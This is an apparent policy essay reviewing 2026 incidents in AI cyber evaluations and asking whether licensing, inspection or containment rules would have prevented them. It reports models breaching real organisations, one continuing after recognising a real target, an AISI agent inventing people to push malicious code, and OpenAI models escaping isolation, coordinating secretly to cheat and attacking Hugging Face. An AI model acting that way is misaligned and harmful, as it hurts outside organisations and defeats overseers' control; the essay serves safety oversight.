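According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found six in which a Claude model had reached real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran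 on 15 real systems. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

The companies describe Irregular's part differently. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that both had missed chances to notice the open connection. Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google said that its Gemini model had entered three websites in May, believing them to be part of the test, as reported by Jha, in *Another 'rogue' AI incident?*

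According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website. They normally check such names, but this website was little known and they missed it. Irregular traces the publicly reported breaches to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three breaches in three different scenarios. An investigator would need both companies' records to explain the difference.

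An exam would probably not have helped. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is simple, and staff at both companies surely knew how to do it, but either nobody checked or nobody checked thoroughly enough.

A licence for the organisation would have helped only if it required a practical check. Irregular already had a procedure for checking fictional names, and a regulator who only read its procedures would have found it. A rule requiring evaluators to try to reach the internet from every test machine before each evaluation would have been much more useful. A developer could put the same rule in its contract without waiting for a licensing law.

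Inspection could also have caught the problem if the inspector had tested the connection on a single affected machine, which would have revealed it in minutes. Reading runs would have been less reliable. Irregular said that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so an inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

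Live monitoring is difficult because the models are supposed to attack targets during the test. Irregular said existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks as suspicious. A monitor for these tests needs a list of the targets in scope, which evaluators have to write before the test begins.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem for a different reason. It had deliberately connected its test machines to the internet so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

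AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, the institute found a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 therefore included at least one such action. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

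AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The institute had no system for monitoring this evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some models broke the limits even when they had a legitimate way to succeed.

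AISI employs more technical staff than most outside evaluators and would easily meet any plausible entry requirement. It had guidelines on isolating models and used tighter network controls in its other evaluations. It said it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider.

A regulator granting a licence in 2024 would have approved the judgment that later proved wrong. An inspection shortly before the test might have caught the error if the inspector had asked what had changed since the last generation of models. Reading a sample of the results would also have been more effective here than at Irregular. Since 10 of the 122 runs were affected, an inspector who read 20 at random would have had about an 85% chance of seeing at least one affected run. However, this check would have come only after the model had acted.

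### OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during one of the company's own tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cyber security test and had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge. Unlike the environment at Irregular, this one had no open connection.

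An exam or a list of approved procedures would probably not have revealed the weakness the agents used, because nobody knew about it. A good inspector could still have asked what would stop a model that got past the first barrier, and who would notice. The answers might have led OpenAI to add a second barrier or monitor the agents' messages.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). AISI said it intended to have METR review its incident too, and Anthropic was discussing doing the same. Three of the main investigations could therefore depend on one small non-profit.

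ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack or in a separate incident with the Kimi model. It also cites a law firm's warning that treating the incidents as one kind of failure could lead organisations to adopt the wrong remedies. The open connection at Irregular required a simple check, AISI's deliberate access required a new decision about risk, and OpenAI's breach required stronger containment.

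### Who would have needed a licence?

None of these evaluators would clearly have needed a licence under the American proposals. Irregular was not writing the kind of official assessment that requires a licence under the FRONTIER Act, and the act's rules for subcontractors are not mainly about keeping a model contained. California's register and the audit in Illinois would not ordinarily cover a test of a model's cyber skills. AISI belongs to a foreign government, and OpenAI's staff work for the developer.

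Instead of licensing evaluators, a law could set containment rules for anyone who tests a frontier model's ability to attack computers. The rules would cover developers and governments too, because the risk to outsiders is the same whoever runs the test. Regulators would not need to judge each evaluator's general competence. The rules could apply only when a model has powerful tools or reduced safeguards, which would leave most academic work unrestricted.

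### How one disclosure led to others

The incidents came to light largely because OpenAI disclosed its own, the Hugging Face attack, on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases and stopped its cyber evaluations. It told Irregular and tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. According to OpenAI's statement on outside testing (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that its models had also been affected.

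Google took longer to tell the public. It detected its May incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, but confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper had reported them. Google argued that it did not need to announce them publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It had informed the three affected companies, but other evaluators might have found their own problems earlier if they had known about Google's.

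A duty to report incidents to other evaluators, even in confidence, could therefore have done more than an exam. A licensing agency could make this duty a condition of the licence. But as with the FRONTIER Act's revocation clause, the threat of losing a licence could discourage evaluators from looking for their own mistakes. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 runs to find six, and a company that feared closure might never have started the review. Protecting evaluators who report promptly would reduce this problem, as long as it did not excuse reckless tests.

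### When the test itself is wrong

An evaluator can follow every instruction and still get a wrong result if the test is faulty. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, are broken. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of the problems.

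The same errors would matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation, though neither of these is one. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model scores at least 70% on a cyber test. The model can solve 90% of the sound tasks, but 30% of all the tasks are broken and reject every answer. Its score is then 63% (0.7 × 90%), so the developer adds no safeguards. If the broken tasks instead accept every answer, a weaker model that solves only 60% of the sound tasks scores 72% (0.7 × 60% + 30%), and the developer must add safeguards that model may not need.

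A second evaluation with the same test would repeat the error. If a regulator approved only a few tests, every licensed evaluator might make that error.

An exam for evaluators would not have removed the faulty questions either, because the people who build a test are often not the ones who run it, and none of the proposed licences is aimed at test builders. An exam might still teach evaluators the useful habit of reading a sample of failed tasks before trusting a score.

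Checking the test directly is more promising. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of 10 has a 97% chance of including at least one. Recognising a broken task takes most of the effort. A software engineer might run a suspicious task in an afternoon, while a specialist might need days to check one difficult proof. A regulator could therefore require a second team to check a sample by hand before a test is used in a release decision, and require test builders to publish corrections and recalculate old scores.

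### One model, two very different scores

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, if tasks the model cheated on count as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they count as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust.

Either choice is defensible. A model that finds the answer in the scoring software has not shown that it can do the task, so scoring the attempt as a failure seems fair. But the model may have been able to do the task honestly and found an easier way. For some dangers, cheating is itself the relevant ability, because a model that can manipulate a test may be able to manipulate other computer systems.

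Suppose a law required extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the threshold on one method and at almost seven times the threshold on the other, so two well-qualified, licensed evaluators could disagree about whether the safeguards applied. An inspector could confirm that each had done the arithmetic properly, but could not say which was right without an agreed rule on which method to use.

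A licensing agency could choose one scoring method. Results from different evaluators would then be easier to compare, but if the agency chose badly, all the results would be wrong in the same direction. A licence that required a single number could also hide the uncertainty that METR reported. A better rule would require the score under each method, along with the number of tasks affected. The agency could then decide which score to use for a particular danger.

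Evaluators can also make cheating harder. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that a model able to write and run code has many unintended ways to complete a task. The scoring must therefore reflect what the evaluator meant the task to measure. Even a test that no model can cheat on may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test's settings.

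### Too little time and too few experts

Short deadlines can lead evaluators to miss a model's abilities or run unsafe tests. Irregular said that its evaluations usually involve thousands of simulations and take about 48 to 72 hours. A team that discovers a fault in its software on the second day may have to choose between repairing it and finishing the test.

Charnock and colleagues note that more time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, correct their mistakes and rerun the tests. They found that the time given to evaluators ranged from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days. Limits on how often an outsider may query a released model can also leave too few results to separate a real effect from chance.

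One proposal is to match evaluators' access to the stakes. Basic access might be enough for a minor update, but an evaluator whose findings will decide a release should be able to inspect the model's internal activity and read detailed information about it. This would help a skilled team that has too little access. A licensing exam would help a team that has plenty of access but elicits the model's abilities poorly, provided the exam kept up with current methods.

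Inspecting each report could at least reveal that an evaluator had been rushed. Licensing the organisation would be less reliable, because its reports can vary in how much they disclose. Staufer and colleagues scored four Google DeepMind documents on how fully they disclosed the context of their evaluations, and the documents' average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2.

Some questions take months to answer, however skilled the evaluators are. Researchers testing whether a model helps novices do laboratory work have to recruit people, train them in safety and let them try. One randomised biology trial published in 2026 had 153 participants and used models from mid-2025. Developers had released stronger models before the results came out.

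Even a trial of that size can reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed without AI. With about 80 people in each of two groups, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 30%, they would need about 290 people per group. If each participant cost $10,000, an invented figure, the trial would cost $5.8 million instead of $1.6 million.

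A licence would not make such a trial faster or cheaper, and might make it more expensive if every laboratory supervisor needed a licence. Shared funding could help, because several developers could test their models in one trial with a single comparison group. Evaluators could also use the results to find which quick tests best predict success in a laboratory, then run those tests on newer models.

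### What people asked for after the incidents

Most of the calls that followed concerned how tests are run and how independent evaluators are. After Meta's disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose incidents. In her letter, she asked Meta who had approved the reduced safeguards, whether anyone had watched the test live, and when the company had told the affected organisation. She did not ask in the letter whether Irregular's staff held a credential, and she did not propose a licence.

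OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. Anthropic said it would check its suppliers more rigorously, and Irregular planned to publish guidance on running cyber tests securely. These measures address the causes of the incidents quite directly, but each company can drop them. A developer under pressure to release a model also has a reason to accept a faster, less careful test.

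Governments became more interested in who evaluates models. According to Jefferson Public Radio, nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers should have to let evaluators work inside the company and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The audit definition matters more for the failures described here, since an evaluator inside a company could still leave a connection open or use a broken test.

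The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A licence could do this if a developer could cite a licensed evaluator's approval after an accident, even though qualifying for the licence had involved no test relevant to what went wrong.

### Supply, price and the control that fits

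Better containment would make evaluations slower and more expensive. Suppose that an evaluation takes three days and safety checks add a fourth. The same staff could then do 25% fewer evaluations, and the price of each would rise by a third if fees followed staff time. Part of that increase would pay for a safer test, and automating the checks should make the increase smaller. If a regulator had suspended Irregular's licence after the breaches, at least four developers would have lost an outside evaluator at once. Stopping only the faulty tests until Irregular had repaired them would have protected the public and reduced the supply of evaluations much less.

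| Failure | Main cause | Exam for individuals | Licence for the organisation | Inspection | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models enter real organisations during Irregular's tests | Unintended internet connection | Unlikely to help | Helps if it requires practical checks | Yes, of the test machines | Connection test before each evaluation, and live monitoring |
| Agents act outside AISI's test | Open access and an outdated view of the risk | No | Unlikely to help | Perhaps, just before the test | Narrow internet access, reviewed for each new generation of models |
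| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Escape from an internal test | No | Proposed licences don't cover it | Perhaps | Containment rules that also bind developers |
| Other evaluators learn of incidents late | No general duty to share them | No | Yes, if reporting is a condition | Partly | Prompt reporting, with protection for those who report |
| Broken tasks in public tests | Errors in questions or scoring | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Yes, if experts check a sample | Checks before use and published corrections |
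| Scores of 11.3 and over 270 hours for one model | No agreed rule on cheating | No | Only if the agency sets a rule | No | An agreed scoring rule, with results under each method |
| Evaluators may miss an ability | Short access or weak elicitation | Helps only with skill | Helps if it brings access | Perhaps, but late | Guaranteed time and access, and repeat tests |
| Laboratory trials cover old models | Slow, expensive work with many participants | No | No | No | Shared funding and quicker tests checked against trials |
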